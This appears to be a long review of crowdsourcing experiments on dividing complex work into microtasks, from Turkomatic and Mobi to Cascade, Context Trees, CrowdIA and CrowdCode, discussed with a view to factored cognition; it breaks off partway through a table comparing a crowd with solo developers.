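Researchers can share this preference for detail. In *Creating Better Action Plans for Writing Tasks via Vocabulary-Based Planning*, Kaur, Williams and colleagues (2018) treated more steps as a sign of a better plan. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to plan how an editor should respond to comments on Wikipedia articles. Some workers wrote the steps freely, while others chose from a list of 18 writing functions, such as adding a sentence about the highlighted text. Workers with the list averaged 87 seconds and 2.5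 steps per plan, compared with 120 seconds and two steps for those who wrote freely.

Having more steps is less dangerous here than in Turkomatic because the list limits how small a step can be. Workers cannot, for example, add a step for acquiring a writing utensil. The share of steps that someone without special knowledge could do was also about 19 percentage points higher with the list than with free planning. But Kaur and colleagues had to build the list by breaking down 264 comments themselves, so they did part of the planning in advance, much as CrowdForge's designers had. They also gave workers ten minutes to skim the article before planning, which is more time than Turkomatic's 20 cents would pay for on an entire task.

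The list helped less when the planners already knew the subject. Eight mentors at a technology company planned revisions to their interns' papers. They took 91 seconds per plan with the list and 96 without it, but the difference was not significant.

### Plans for people who know the job

Workers can write useful plans when the person who asked for the plan also carries it out. In *TaskGenies*, Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues (2013) asked 280 people to list 20 things they needed to do. One group received plans written by Mechanical Turk workers, who earned four cents a task. A second group received emails at the same times encouraging them to make their own plans, and a third received neither.

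A week later, people who had received the workers' plans reported finishing 47.1% of their tasks, compared with 40.0% for those who were told to plan and 37.8% for those left alone. The plans helped most with tasks their owners considered high-level. People finished 44.3% of these with a plan and 29.7% when left alone.

In this experiment, nobody had to merge anything, and the owner of a task knew its purpose, remembered the last step while doing the next and could ignore a silly suggestion. Turkomatic passed similar plans to a series of strangers, who could do none of this. The contrast suggests that much of the difficulty is in dividing a job between people, and that listing the steps is comparatively easy.

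The planners in TaskGenies sometimes lacked context too. One complained about having to break down a task that said only "Plan SOP". Kokkalis and colleagues report that plans significantly helped with tasks that outside raters could understand (a gain of 8.6 percentage points across 1,721 tasks), but not with those that needed more context (8.2 points across 352 tasks). The gains were nearly equal, so the difference in significance may reflect little more than the number of tasks. For tasks that raters called too vague, the gain was about two points, but there were only 183 of them.

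In a further experiment, the team compared four ways of getting plans for ten tasks. In the three simpler workflows, about a third of the plans were spam or solved the wrong problem. For the task of reading the rest of the book *The Hidden Reality*, one worker split the task description into separate words, starting with "read" and "the". Another wrote that they were already reading it. When each worker improved the previous plan, "Week 1: Read chapters 1-3" became a separate step for every chapter, so revision also divided the plans into smaller steps without making them more useful.

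Rewriting the instructions several times didn't solve the problem, but when workers had to rate plans for other tasks before writing their own, only a couple of plans had these faults. Workers then wrote two steps before the program showed them other people's suggestions, and each worker was responsible for a complete plan. One member of the team rated all the plans without knowing which workflow had produced them, and this method's plans had the highest average rating.

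Some of Turkomatic's bad divisions may therefore have come from workers who didn't understand what a good division looked like, which a requester can fix with examples and practice. This wouldn't supply the missing context, because even a worker trained to plan well can receive the word "chairs" and plan a trip to a furniture shop.

### Better workers and a requester who watches

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried the algorithm with five expert workers instead of the open crowd, and the results improved. Skilled people can presumably judge what size of step is useful and notice when a task no longer makes sense. Each of the five may also have done several tasks within the same job, and so remembered more of it than workers in an anonymous crowd would. The trial doesn't separate these explanations. If memory made much of the difference, the experts did better partly because the job was split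 among fewer people.

The other fix was to let the requester supervise. Turkomatic displayed the tree of tasks as workers built it, and the requester could reject a bad branch and have the crowd try again. The requester had to intervene three times for the list and four times for the essay.

Three corrections is a small number, and a requester who catches a bad division early avoids paying for all the work beneath it. But the requester knows what the request means and can see the whole tree, so each correction supplies what the workers lack. Those three corrections could therefore contain much of the thinking that went into the list. The count also leaves out the time the requester spent watching branches that turned out to be fine.

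These informal trials can't show how often Turkomatic would succeed on a given kind of request, since a single good essay or bad road trip plan might have been due to chance. Without repeated runs of the same request, we also can't tell how much of the improvement came from supervision rather than from a different group of workers. The trials also didn't include a comparison with one person paid the same amount to do the whole job, which is the comparison a requester would most want.

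The runs are better evidence of how this kind of process fails. A single run is enough to show that a task can lose its meaning as workers split it into subtasks, or that voters can approve a plan nobody can carry out. The failures also involve different parts of the algorithm, so no single adjustment would fix them all. For example, raising the price from 20 cents to a dollar might reduce needless splitting, but it wouldn't help a worker who doesn't know which chairs to look for.

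### One move each

Other researchers were looking for ways to share more context between workers. In *Crowdsourcing General Computation*, Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2011) proposed letting crowds decide whether to solve a problem or divide it further, much as Turkomatic's workers did. They also ran a small experiment with the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame until they are in order. Each worker could make only one move.

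Workers could get stuck, with successive people returning the board to earlier positions. This resembles Turkomatic's cycles, except that here everybody could see the whole board, though not the intention behind previous moves. A good solution to this puzzle often requires moving a tile away from its proper place for a while, and the next worker may take such a move for a mistake and reverse it.

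The team then showed each worker the previous move and a short explanation of it. In one case, a worker spotted a useful sequence of moves and described it to the next person, which saved many steps. The team reported no success rates, only that such notes can be very useful in some cases. The example is still helpful for factored cognition, because a sentence or two takes little time to read and can convey a plan that isn't visible in the current state of the work.

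Dividing a goal is much safer if nobody has to recombine the parts. *Towards Large-Scale Collaborative Planning* (Law and Zhang, 2011) presented CrowdPlan, a system that broke a broad search query into smaller goals and found search results for each one. People could use each suggestion separately. Kokkalis and colleagues noticed that some of CrowdPlan's published plans contained nearly identical steps, but a repeated suggestion wastes only a little of the reader's time.

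### Mobi and the shared itinerary

A holiday itinerary can't be handled this way, because its parts have to share the same hours. In *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints*, Zhang, Law and colleagues use the term "global constraints" for conditions that a solution has to meet as a whole. Their 2012 system, Mobi, abandoned decomposition and had every worker edit the same plan.

The requester described the trip in ordinary language and could add countable requirements, such as exactly one lunch or at least two hours of "cool artsy things". Workers saw the description, a list of everyone's ideas, the current itinerary and a map. They could add an activity, change its length, move it or remove it, and Mobi immediately recalculated the travel times. A worker could submit after any change, however small, and earned 15 cents.

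When the plan broke a countable requirement, such as including a lunch or ending by 9 pm, the software added that requirement to a to-do list at the top of the ideas. It didn't have to interpret a category like "artsy thing", because the worker who suggested an activity also chose which of the requester's categories it belonged to. The software only had to add up the hours in each category.

This division of labour is useful because people judge whether a gallery is artsy and worth visiting, while the computer redoes the tedious arithmetic after every edit. But the count is only as accurate as the labels. If someone labels a sandwich shop as artsy, the software will treat the requirement as met.

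To test the to-do list, Zhang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers plan day trips in eight American cities, once with the list and once without. They posted the two versions in a different order for half of the cities. The results, in numbers of submitted tasks, were:

| Average number of tasks needed | With to-do list | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To meet all the requester's countable requirements | 16.5 | 39.5 |
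| To meet these and fit the available time | 22.5 | 45.4 |
| To repair a requirement that the plan had broken | 5.6 | 10.5 |

All three differences were statistically significant (p = 0.008 for the first). At 15 cents a task, meeting the countable requirements cost about $2.48 with the list and $5.93 without it. The real gap was larger because some plans made without the list still hadn't met all the requirements when the experiment ended, and the team counted only the tasks completed by then.

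Workers without the list could still see the whole itinerary but needed more than twice as many tasks. On the Chicago itinerary, a worker using the list broke a requirement, then kept editing until the plan met every requirement again. Without the list, workers left a similar fault unrepaired for a long time. Evidently, people who can see the whole plan won't necessarily check it, which is consistent with the contradictions that remained in Mechanical Novel's stories.

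The experiment measured how quickly workers did the tasks on the list, which is a fairly easy test for the list to pass. It didn't compare the quality of the finished trips. It also didn't compare Mobi with a system that divided the work or with one person planning alone, so the value of the shared page itself remains untested.

Some evidence suggests that the page helped people build on each other's work. About half of the edits to the list of ideas changed an existing idea, and 72% of those changed somebody else's. The Washington itinerary took 50 tasks and cost $7.50. Its 13 activities were chosen from 28 suggestions, and eight of its 21 workers contributed winning ideas. Workers occasionally left notes for one another. One asked "why are we eating so much dinner?", which required looking at the plan for the whole day.

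### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Zhang and colleagues then recruited people who were planning real trips to American cities, and report the answers of ten of them. On average, they rated the activities 4.03 out of 5, and all ten said the itinerary met most or all of their requirements. Seven said they would be likely to use Mobi again, and three had used the itinerary or its ideas on their trips. The study had no comparison group and each traveller received $30, so these ratings don't show that Mobi was better than a guidebook.

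Three travellers complained about problems they had not thought to mention in advance. One was afraid of bungee jumping, another was too young for a wine tasting, and a third said the day had "far far far too much" in it. The team entered two travellers' complaints as to-do items, and within a few tasks workers had removed activities and rearranged the day.

Much as in Turkomatic, the requester in Mobi looked at the result, noticed what was wrong and sent it back. Correction was easier in Mobi because the next worker could see the complaint beside the whole plan and change anything in it, whereas in Turkomatic it meant discarding a branch and creating another.

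Better software could perhaps have caught the overfull day. *Herding the Crowd* (Talamadupula and Kambhampati, 2013) argues that checks like Mobi's are a primitive form of automated planning, and that their success is a reason to try more advanced forms. It also explains that this is difficult because a program with complete knowledge of the visitor's preferences wouldn't need the crowd, and a program without it might flag a good plan as a bad one. For example, it might flag a campus tour as inefficient for going from one corner to another, even though the visitor had a vague wish to see the campus and the longer walk satisfies it.

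Mobi is evidence that factored cognition can work with small contributions, but not that it can work when each worker sees little context. Workers could stop after a single edit, but they saw the entire plan while making it. A day trip with about a dozen activities, like Mechanical Novel's stories, is short enough for every worker to take in.

The automatic checks are also hard to transfer. Zhang and colleagues give the essay as another task with global constraints, since its tone, structure and balance have to hold throughout. A program can count lunches once workers have labelled them, but counting the paragraphs labelled as fair can't establish that an essay is balanced, because each paragraph might be fair to the view it describes while the essay leaves out the strongest objection.

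## The Knowledge Accelerator and synthesis by workers who see only parts

Mobi's workers could all read the whole itinerary because a day trip fits on one page. Many jobs involve far more material. Someone repairing a games console may have to read dozens of forum posts, and a detective hundreds of statements. Such work usually produces a set of categories, a summary or an explanation, each of which depends on the material as a whole. A worker can't judge whether a scene is the most important in a novel without some idea of the other scenes, or whether "air travel" is a useful heading without knowing how many notes are about flying.

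Between 2013 and 2018, several teams built systems in which no worker had to read everything. Each system used a different method to make up for what a worker hadn't read.

### An article whose structure comes last

In 2016, Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang and Aniket Kittur of Carnegie Mellon and Ji Eun Kim of Bosch presented the Knowledge Accelerator, a system that researched a question on the web and produced an article about it. CrowdForge, which Kittur's team had built five years earlier, began with an outline by someone who might know little about the subject. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) reports that Kittur now argued that people doing research instead gather information first, decide what is important and what is missing, and only then arrange it.

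One of the test questions was how to unclog a bathroom drain. Some workers found web pages, and others clipped useful passages from them. A clip might explain how to pull hair out with a bent wire, recommend vinegar and baking soda, or warn that chemical cleaners damage old pipes. Workers and a machine-learning program sorted the clips into topics. Workers then turned the topics into an article and added pictures. Dubrow reports in *Crowd Augmented Cognition* that a task paid $1 for five to ten minutes of work.

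Sorting is the hardest of these steps to divide. A worker whose eight clips all happen to be about vinegar may split them too finely, while a worker with eight unrelated clips may lump them together. Alloy, the program for this step, let workers search the whole collection for clips that belonged with the ones they had picked out. It learned from their choices how to sort the rest.

Once the clips are grouped, a worker writing about chemical cleaners needs only the passages on that topic. That worker also has a larger task than a CrowdForge worker who looked up one fact. In ten minutes, the writer can notice that two passages disagree about bleach and decide what the article should say.

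The computer captured very little of the big picture, although Carnegie Mellon wrote in its headline that only the computer saw it. Alloy could record that certain passages belonged together, but it could not determine that a reader with a blocked drain should try the wire before the chemicals. A person who writes only one section can't easily decide that either.

The team tested the system on 11 questions, and each article cost about $100 to produce. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, some of which were written by well-known experts. The comparison pages included the top five Google results and any source that the articles cited more than three times. The exception was travel, which included a question about day trips from Barcelona. Kittur explained that travel is a major business online, and Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans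 and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016) adds that travel sites work hard to curate good resources.

The ratings therefore depended partly on what the articles were compared with. An article that collects advice from many pages has an advantage over any single page, but this advantage seems to disappear when a travel editor has already collected the advice. A tougher comparison would be with one person doing the same job. At the Knowledge Accelerator's rate of pay, $100 buys between eight and 17 hours of work, which would give one person time to research a question about drains thoroughly. Reviewers can also give a high rating to a clear article that recommends a bad repair, because they don't have to try the advice.

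Kittur thought the cost might fall substantially if the system presented its findings as a list instead of a coherent article. Apparently a good part of the $100 went on making the pieces read as one text. A list might be enough for another of the test questions, about a PlayStation with a solid yellow light, because the reader can try one repair after another. Bosch was already adapting the system for diagnostic and repair information, which readers can often use in this way.

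### Categories that nobody compared

An earlier system, *Cascade* (Chilton, Little and colleagues, 2013), used only short tasks and counting to turn loose collections, such as 100 people's travel tips, into taxonomies. A taxonomy is a set of categories with narrower categories inside them.

The team first had each worker improve a shared taxonomy, much as Little's workers had improved descriptions of pictures. By the time the taxonomy had 50 categories, a worker had to read all of them to place one tip, and people struggled to decide what to do next. They then had workers compare category names, but some thought "air travel" meant the same as "flying", while others thought it was broader. When workers instead saw eight to ten tips and had to name categories that fit at least two, they chose useless names like "good tips".

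Chilton and colleagues concluded that people don't agree on how two abstract names are related, but can usually agree on whether a particular tip is about air travel. Cascade's workers therefore never compare categories. They do three kinds of task, and the program works out how the categories are related by counting the tips they share:

```
Generate:     up to 8 tips → a suggested label for each
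Select best:  1 tip and its suggested labels → the best label
Categorize:   1 tip and up to 7 labels → yes or no for each label
```

Suppose the collection has only six tips. Five workers each suggest a label for every tip. For the tip about carrying an empty water bottle through airport security, they suggest "airport security", "saving money", "drinks", "queues" and "good advice". Five workers then vote for the best label. Three choose "airport security" and two choose "saving money". Both labels go forward because a label needs only two votes.

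Suppose five labels survive this stage across all the tips. Workers now judge every tip against every label, in two rounds. Chilton and colleagues had noticed that people tend to tick at least one label in any group, even if none fits well. The first round therefore only produces a shortlist, for which a label needs two votes out of five. In the second round, workers see the shortlisted labels together, which makes it easier to tell a good fit from a poor one, and a label needs four votes out of five. The second-round votes might look like this, with a dash where the first round had already removed the label:

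| Tip | Air travel | Flying | Airport security | Saving money | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare fares on several sites | 5 | 5 | – | 5 | – |
| 2. Carry an empty bottle through security | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Wear slip-on shoes for the security check | 5 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| 4. Ask for a seat in an exit row | 5 | 5 | – | – | – |
| 5. Take the train to the airport | 4 | 2 | – | 4 | – |
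| 6. Have lunch at the local market | – | – | – | 4 | 5 |
| Tips with at least four votes | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The program removes "food", since a category needs at least two tips. All four tips under "flying" are also under "air travel", where they make up 80% of the total. Both shares are above Cascade's limit of 75%, so the program treats the two categories as duplicates and deletes the smaller one. Both tips under "airport security" are also under "air travel", but they are only 40% of that category, so "airport security" goes inside it. "Saving money" shares three of its four tips with "air travel". That is exactly 75%, and the rule requires more, so it remains separate:

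```
Air travel (1, 2, 3, 4, 5)
    Airport security (2, 3)
Saving money (1, 2, 5, 6)
```

If one worker decides that lunch at the market isn't about saving money, that tip drops to three votes and leaves the category. The remaining three tips are all about air travel, so the program puts "saving money" inside "air travel", which wrongly implies that people save money only on flights. The lunch tip no longer has a category, so Cascade has to start again with it.

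The real taxonomies contained mistakes of this kind. In a collection of tips about working on side projects in the evening, the program put "commitment" inside "prioritizing" because over three-quarters of the commitment tips were also in "prioritizing". The individual votes may all have been reasonable, but the mistake came from assuming that a large overlap means one idea is part of the other.

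The team tested Cascade on three sets of answers from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and paid four professional information architects to organize the same answers. Chilton and colleagues then judged which categories matched:

| | Editing your writing (22 tips) | Side projects (67) | Travel (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade's categories that an expert also named | 47% | 50% | 53% |
| An expert's categories that another expert also named | 32% | 70% | 64% |

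Cascade's agreement with the experts averages 50%, and the experts' agreement with each other averages 55%, so the paper puts Cascade at 91% of the experts' level. This comparison favors Cascade because its categories could match any of four experts, while an expert's could match only the other three. The smallest collection, on which the experts hardly agreed, also raises the average considerably. On the two larger ones, Cascade reached 71% and 83% of the experts' level.

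The nesting was often good. In the travel taxonomy, 23 categories were nested correctly, such as "flight layovers" inside "flights" inside "air travel tips", and three were nested incorrectly. Across all the taxonomies, the team found an average of 18.5 errors per 100 categories, counting duplicates, missing links and wrong links.

Cascade used more than six times as much labour as an expert, largely because five people did every step. The travel taxonomy cost $224, compared with $71 for an expert. But the average task took about 21 seconds, and the team calculated that with enough workers working at once, a taxonomy could be ready in five minutes. In *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2013) later did the most expensive step, judging tips against labels, with less than a tenth of the labour and comparable quality.

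### Summaries up, ratings down

Counting works for categories because each tip can be judged by itself, but a scene in a story may matter only because of another scene. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) used a detective story, *Hard Feelings*, in which two police officers are accused of leaving a man to die in a burning flat. One says the man's forehead was cold, so he was already dead, but her partner says he felt warm.

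Both turn out to be telling the truth. Her partner had just been patting snow onto a burned man outside, while she had been feeling her way along a hot wall, so the same skin felt warm to her partner and cold to her. Seen alone, the snow is ordinary first aid and the wall is something she touched on the way in.

Verroios and Bernstein split the 4,193-word story into 29 passages. Workers summarized four neighbouring passages at a time. Other workers read several summaries of each group, voted for the best and combined three groups into a new summary. Workers repeated this step until one summary covered the whole story. The requester supplied a list of the characters' names, because workers might otherwise use a character's first name in one summary and surname in the next.

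New workers then went back down the levels, starting with the summary of the whole story. They read it, described the most important event in each of the story's main parts and rated that event from 1 to 7. Others did the same for smaller parts, with all the higher-level summaries on the screen, until they reached the original passages.

People tend to overrate whatever they have just studied, and some never give a 7. The program corrects for this by dividing each rating by the worker's highest rating in that task, then multiplying by the score of the larger part:

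```
score = (rating ÷ worker's highest rating) × score of the larger part
```

If a subplot has a score of 0.5 and a worker rates its three scenes 3, 3 and 6, the scenes get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. No scene can score higher than the subplot it belongs to. This stops an exciting scene in a minor subplot from looking like the climax, but if the summary above a passage leaves out why the passage matters, ratings at the lower level can't correct for the omission.

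To measure accuracy, the team had four experienced freelancers read the story and rank its passages, and did the same with a 104-minute film. It then checked how many of each method's top choices the freelancers had also put at the top. These were the costs of collecting four workers' opinions on everything:

| | Story | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker sees four neighbouring passages or scenes | $22 | $60 |
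| Context tree | $70 | $210 |
| Each worker sees everything | $40 | $80 |

When choosing fewer than 12 passages from the story, the context tree was on average about 50% more accurate than workers who saw only four passages. For the film, it was three to four times as accurate when choosing fewer than nine scenes. It came close to the accuracy of workers who had seen everything, although those workers were still significantly better at choosing six passages from the story.

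For a story of this length, letting people read it worked best and cost much less than the tree. Context trees are meant for material too long for one worker. Verroios and Bernstein estimate that a tree with groups of about four costs three times as much as a single pass through the material, and that this ratio barely changes as the material gets longer. But longer material needs more layers of summaries. If each summary keeps a given minor detail 80% of the time, the detail survives three layers 51% of the time. Two such details both survive only 26% of the time.

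In a sample result that the team printed, the snow and the hot wall both made the top five, as they did in the freelancers' ranking. This is impressive, but the task was much easier because the officer explains the two clues together near the end of the story and demonstrates the effect with cups of hot and cold water. A summary of that scene could carry the explanation to the top of the tree, and workers rating the earlier passages could then see why the snow mattered. Without that explanation, somebody would have had to notice two apparently trivial details in different parts of the story and connect them.

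The team also tested how much of the benefit came from the top summary alone. For the story, workers who had only that summary and a few passages did about as well as workers who had the full tree. For the film, they did significantly worse, probably because the one-paragraph summary left out too much of the plot.

A much larger test used a grid of 462,400 words. Related words formed the shapes of letters and numbers, and sequences of these formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward pass, most of the player's racket and torso was missing. The program then gave workers the earlier material again, and they used the rough picture to judge which letters and numbers mattered. This made the missing parts much clearer.

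### The clue that nobody wrote down

A real investigation has no final scene in which somebody explains the clues. Li, Luther and North (2018), in *CrowdIA*, divided the solving of a mystery into five stages, based on a model of how intelligence analysts work:

```
1. Choose the relevant documents
2. Extract facts from them
3. Tag each fact with a suspect or place and the kind of evidence
4. Compare the suspects or places, two at a time
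5. Write up the winner as an explanation
```

Li and colleagues first asked workers to draw diagrams linking the facts, but the next workers couldn't follow the diagrams. Tags were easier to pass on. In a murder case, for example, a worker tagged a fact as evidence of means, motive or opportunity, and the program collected all the facts about each suspect into a profile.

The program gave workers a "context slice", a small set of material likely to belong together, usually because it mentioned the same people or places. When the task was to choose documents, a slice had at most 600 words, or about two minutes' reading. In one case, a document said that a man's carpet shop in New Jersey had caught fire, and another said that police had found explosives in the shop. A worker combined these into the fact that the man's shop contained explosives. Isolated workers miss this kind of connection,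 but this worker could make it because both documents mentioned the shop.

The crowd solved the two simpler mysteries. In the easier one, five workers, one for each stage, inferred from a girl's muddy shoes that she had trampled a flowerbed. In the other, 76 workers identified the murderer in a case based on the board game Clue.

The hardest mystery came from training material for intelligence analysts. It had 13 documents, and 135 workers tried to find the target of a planned bomb attack. By one vote, they chose North Bergen, where the terrorists had stored the bomb, over the correct answer, the New York Stock Exchange. One voter reasoned that the explosives had been found in New Jersey. The final write-up was clear and confident, but it described a fire in a carpet shop instead of the coming attack.

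The main mistake probably happened much earlier. One document showed that a terrorist worked at the stock exchange, but nobody extracted this in the second stage. The job seemed unimportant without the evidence that this person was involved in a bomb plot. The workers who later compared the targets couldn't see it because they had only the facts that earlier workers had extracted.

CrowdIA recovered when its first stage let through an irrelevant document, because workers in the third stage gave the document's facts no tags and those facts were dropped. Later workers can discard irrelevant information when they see it, but they can't notice a fact that never reached them. Extra votes on the final answer wouldn't have supplied the missing fact either, just as more readers didn't help when CrowdForge's science writers all overlooked the same finding.

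As with the detective story, it isn't clear that splitting the case was worthwhile. Each document in this training set has 33 to 210 words, so at the reading speed Li and colleagues assumed, one person could read 13 of them in about nine minutes. The average times they report for the 135 workers add up to about 29 hours, although some of that was probably idle time. The study didn't compare these workers with people who read everything. But reading the documents is much easier than solving the case, so one person might have failed too.

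In *Dropping the Baton* (2019), Li, Manns and colleagues went on to study how mistakes spread from one stage to the next. Their experiments with 325 workers showed that performance depended on both the amount and the quality of the material each person received. A bad result at one stage can therefore make even a careful worker at the next stage less reliable.

### Going back to the originals

The four systems gave workers quite different things in place of the whole:

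| System | What workers received from earlier ones | What could still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Accelerator | Passages on one topic | How the topics bear on each other |
| Cascade | Labels for one item at a time | Whether an overlap means anything |
| Context Trees | Summaries of the surrounding story | Details that looked minor to a summarizer |
| CrowdIA | Extracted facts, then profiles | Facts that looked irrelevant when read |

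Short summaries and facts save reading time, but someone has to decide what to leave out before anyone knows the answer. More context at the start would help only partly. The worker who read about the stock exchange job could have seen twice as many documents and still not known that the question would come down to two places.

A better remedy is to return to the original material once there is a theory to test. Workers on the tennis puzzle did this, as did people who tried the bomb mystery alone in an early version of CrowdIA. All of them went back to revise earlier steps, and most of those in the early study added documents and facts they had first passed over. Li and colleagues tested only the forward direction, so the crowd could not go back.

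The 2018 design included a way to go back and correct a faulty stage. Someone would identify the stage and describe the problem, and new workers would receive that criticism with the relevant part of the original material. The design suggested starting with an expert as the reviewer. In the bomb case, that expert would have to notice that a fact about somebody's job was missing. That is hard to do without reading the documents, and noticing it nearly solves the mystery. Li developed the method further in a doctoral dissertation, *Solving Mysteries with Crowds* (2020).

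## CrowdCode and programming in microtasks

Workers in CrowdIA could not go back and correct an earlier stage, but a crowd writing software has to, because the parts of a program must fit together exactly. If one worker's code expects the day before the month and another's sends the month first, the program will crash or, worse, give wrong answers without crashing. Programmers also discover new tasks as they work, so nobody can list them all in advance.

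Programming suits microtasks well in other ways. Programs already consist of functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs and return an output. A computer can check a function with a unit test, which runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Repeating the test costs almost nothing, whereas Soylent had to pay new voters for every paragraph.

### Tasks generated from the code

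In *Microtask Programming* (2014), LaToza, Towne and colleagues presented CrowdCode, a website where a crowd writes small programs in JavaScript. The requester describes the main functions in words and gives each a signature, which lists its name, inputs and the type of data it returns. The requester also defines the data types, such as what information a checkers board contains.

In an earlier system, Collabode, a programmer wrote each microtask by hand, then had to answer workers' questions and look for subtle bugs in what they sent back. CrowdCode instead generates the tasks itself by keeping track of the state of each function:

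| State of the function | Next microtask |
|---|---|
| It has no description | Write a description and signature |
| Its code is incomplete | Edit the function |
| It fails a test | Debug it |

A worker who can't finish a function leaves notes in plain language about what remains, and CrowdCode posts another editing task. A worker can also ask for a new function by describing what it should do. Another worker then searches for an existing function that does the same thing, to avoid duplicates. The search could still miss a duplicate if two workers asked for the same function at nearly the same time.

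Only one worker at a time can edit a given function. This stops people from overwriting each other's code, but a slow worker can delay everyone else. In an informal trial, one person kept a function for 66 minutes. Later versions limited each task to ten minutes, and the research organization Ought subsequently used the same limit in a programming experiment.

Workers see the function they are editing and the descriptions of the data types, but not the rest of the program. To make this workable, CrowdCode requires functions to do nothing except return an output. In ordinary programs, a function can also change data that other functions use, and these changes can be hard to trace. LaToza, Towne and van der Hoek, in *Harnessing the Crowd* (2014), mention a developer who spent 83 minutes working out where and how one data structure was being changed. Because CrowdCode doesn't allow such changes,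 a crowd can write the rules of a game but not its user interface.

### Following one function

Another paper called *Microtask Programming* (2018), by LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, describes a fuller version of the system that added reviews. Workers rate most submissions from one to five stars, and any submission rated three or less goes to someone else for revision.

The paper illustrates the process with a drawing program. A worker is writing `moveElement`, which moves a shape, and decides that a separate function, `validElementType`, should first check that the shape is valid. This request leads to a series of tasks:

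```
Search:             does an existing function already do this? (no)
Write description:  what validElementType does, its inputs and its output
Edit function:      write the code          } these two can
Write test cases:   list what to test       } happen in parallel
Write test:         turn each listed case into a unit test
Write call:         make moveElement use validElementType
```

Suppose `moveElement` then fails a test. The worker who gets the debugging task can't see the code of `validElementType`, but can see that it returned "false" for a shape that should be valid. The worker changes that answer to "true" and reruns the test. The test passes, so the fault must be in `validElementType`. CrowdCode turns the corrected answer into a new test for that function, which fails and produces a debugging task for another worker.

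The next worker finds that `validElementType` needs another input and adds it to the signature. Every function that calls `validElementType` is now out of date, and so are its tests. CrowdCode posts a task to update each one.

CrowdCode sends these notices only when a signature changes. An early prototype also sent them when a description changed, but workers often edited descriptions just to fix typos, so the notices created a lot of pointless work. If a worker changes what a function does but not its signature, the people working on other functions find out only if a test fails.

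Following a fault from function to function in this way deals well with limited context. Each worker needs to understand only one function, and the evidence reaches the function that contains the fault. But the studies barely tested how workers update callers. In the two five-hour sessions of the 2018 study, workers changed only two function signatures.

### Checkers in 14 hours

In the first study, 12 people with graduate training in computing or related fields worked at the same time in separate rooms. The researchers asked them to write the rules of checkers, starting from descriptions of two functions and several data types. They did not finish the game, but in 14.25 person-hours they wrote 480 lines of code in 16 functions, along with 61 unit tests.

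Some participants liked seeing so little of the program. One said, "I had to keep less context in my head". Others wanted to know more about what everyone else was doing, and a majority thought more communication would help them work effectively.

The worst coordination problem came from mistakes that later workers could see but not correct. Some workers chose the wrong data type when describing a function, such as plain text instead of one of the types defined for checkers. The workers who wrote the tests couldn't report the mistake, so they had to write tests with the wrong type. CrowdForge's workers similarly had to work from a bad outline. LaToza and colleagues concluded that a crowd must be able to correct anything its members have entered.

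CrowdCode also failed to flag some invalid code, which stopped the tests from running and kept some workers from finishing their debugging tasks. At the start, some workers had nothing to do because the job had been divided into only two functions, and the workers writing them took a long time.

### Two readings of one description

In LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues' *Ask the Crowd* (2015), 20 people built the logic of a simple spreadsheet over 30 hours, coming and going as they liked. They could post questions about the project, such as which spreadsheet formulas to support, and anyone could answer. All 26 questions eventually got an answer, but only a quarter got one from another worker within five minutes. Workers had ten minutes per task, so they often had to guess.

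One worker wrote a function and others wrote its tests from the same description, which they often interpreted differently. Workers didn't ask about many of these conflicts because they didn't realize there was more than one interpretation. These conflicts appeared only when the tests ran, and fixing them often took a lot of rework.

A failed test shows that the code and the test conflict, but someone still has to decide which is right. In the 2018 study, 14 developers in two groups wrote part of a drawing program. They reported 63 problems with other people's work, 43 of them while writing tests, mostly because a test case was unclear. One test case called for checking that an element was "correctly well-formed" without defining the term.

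The developers wrote 490 lines of program code and 2,920 lines of tests. Many of the tests were redundant. The person who listed the test cases was rated on thoroughness, while other people had to write the tests, so that person had little reason to keep the list short.

Neither group finished. To see how close they came, the researchers edited each program until it passed a set of tests that the developers had not seen. They changed seven lines and added six in one group's program, and changed 33 and added 69 in the other's. This is a good result for people who each saw one function at a time, but it also shows how much two groups can differ with the same instructions.

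### One behaviour at a time

In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2021), Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues instead had one worker take a single behaviour of a function from test to code. For a to-do list, a behaviour might be rejecting a due date in the wrong format. The worker finds a behaviour in the description that nobody has implemented, writes a test for it, writes the code, runs the tests and fixes any problems. Another worker then reviews the result.

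Because the same person interprets the description for both the code and the tests, the two are less likely to conflict. Workers also find out whether their code runs before they submit it. They had up to 15 minutes, and half of the submitted implementation tasks took about four minutes or less.

However, the new division removes a check for misunderstandings. When different people write the code and the test, a disagreement between the two can reveal that someone misread the description. A worker who misreads it and writes both can produce a test that confirms the mistake. The reviewer may notice the mistake, but only by reading the work.

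Nine workers used this method to build the part of a to-do application that stores and retrieves tasks. Their code passed the researchers' own tests for 27 of 34 behaviours. One missing condition in one function caused four of the seven failures, so the program had only four defects. The workers' 36 tests and 175 reviews did not prevent these defects.

The four studies can't show which method was faster, because the projects were different, but they do show how much effort went into very small programs:

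| Project | Workers | Hours | Lines of program code | Lines of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 12 | 14.25 | 480 | not given |
| Spreadsheet | 20 | 52 | 353 | 2,202 |
| Drawing | 14 | 44 | 490 | 2,920 |
| To-do list | 9 | 21 | 216 | 397 |

The hours for the last three projects include only time spent on microtasks. Even so, workers wrote about 7 to 11 lines of program code an hour, compared with 34 in the checkers study. Reviews probably account for some of the difference, since the checkers study had none and reviews took 37% of the working time on the drawing program.

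### Seven developers against one

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza compared the behaviour-driven method with ordinary development. They randomly assigned 28 developers either to work alone or to join one of two crowds of seven. Everyone had the same descriptions of part of an online shop and 205 minutes to program it. The researchers then tested the code for 39 behaviours.

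| Average result | One developer (14 sessions) | Crowd of seven (2 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to first line of code | 52 | 39 |
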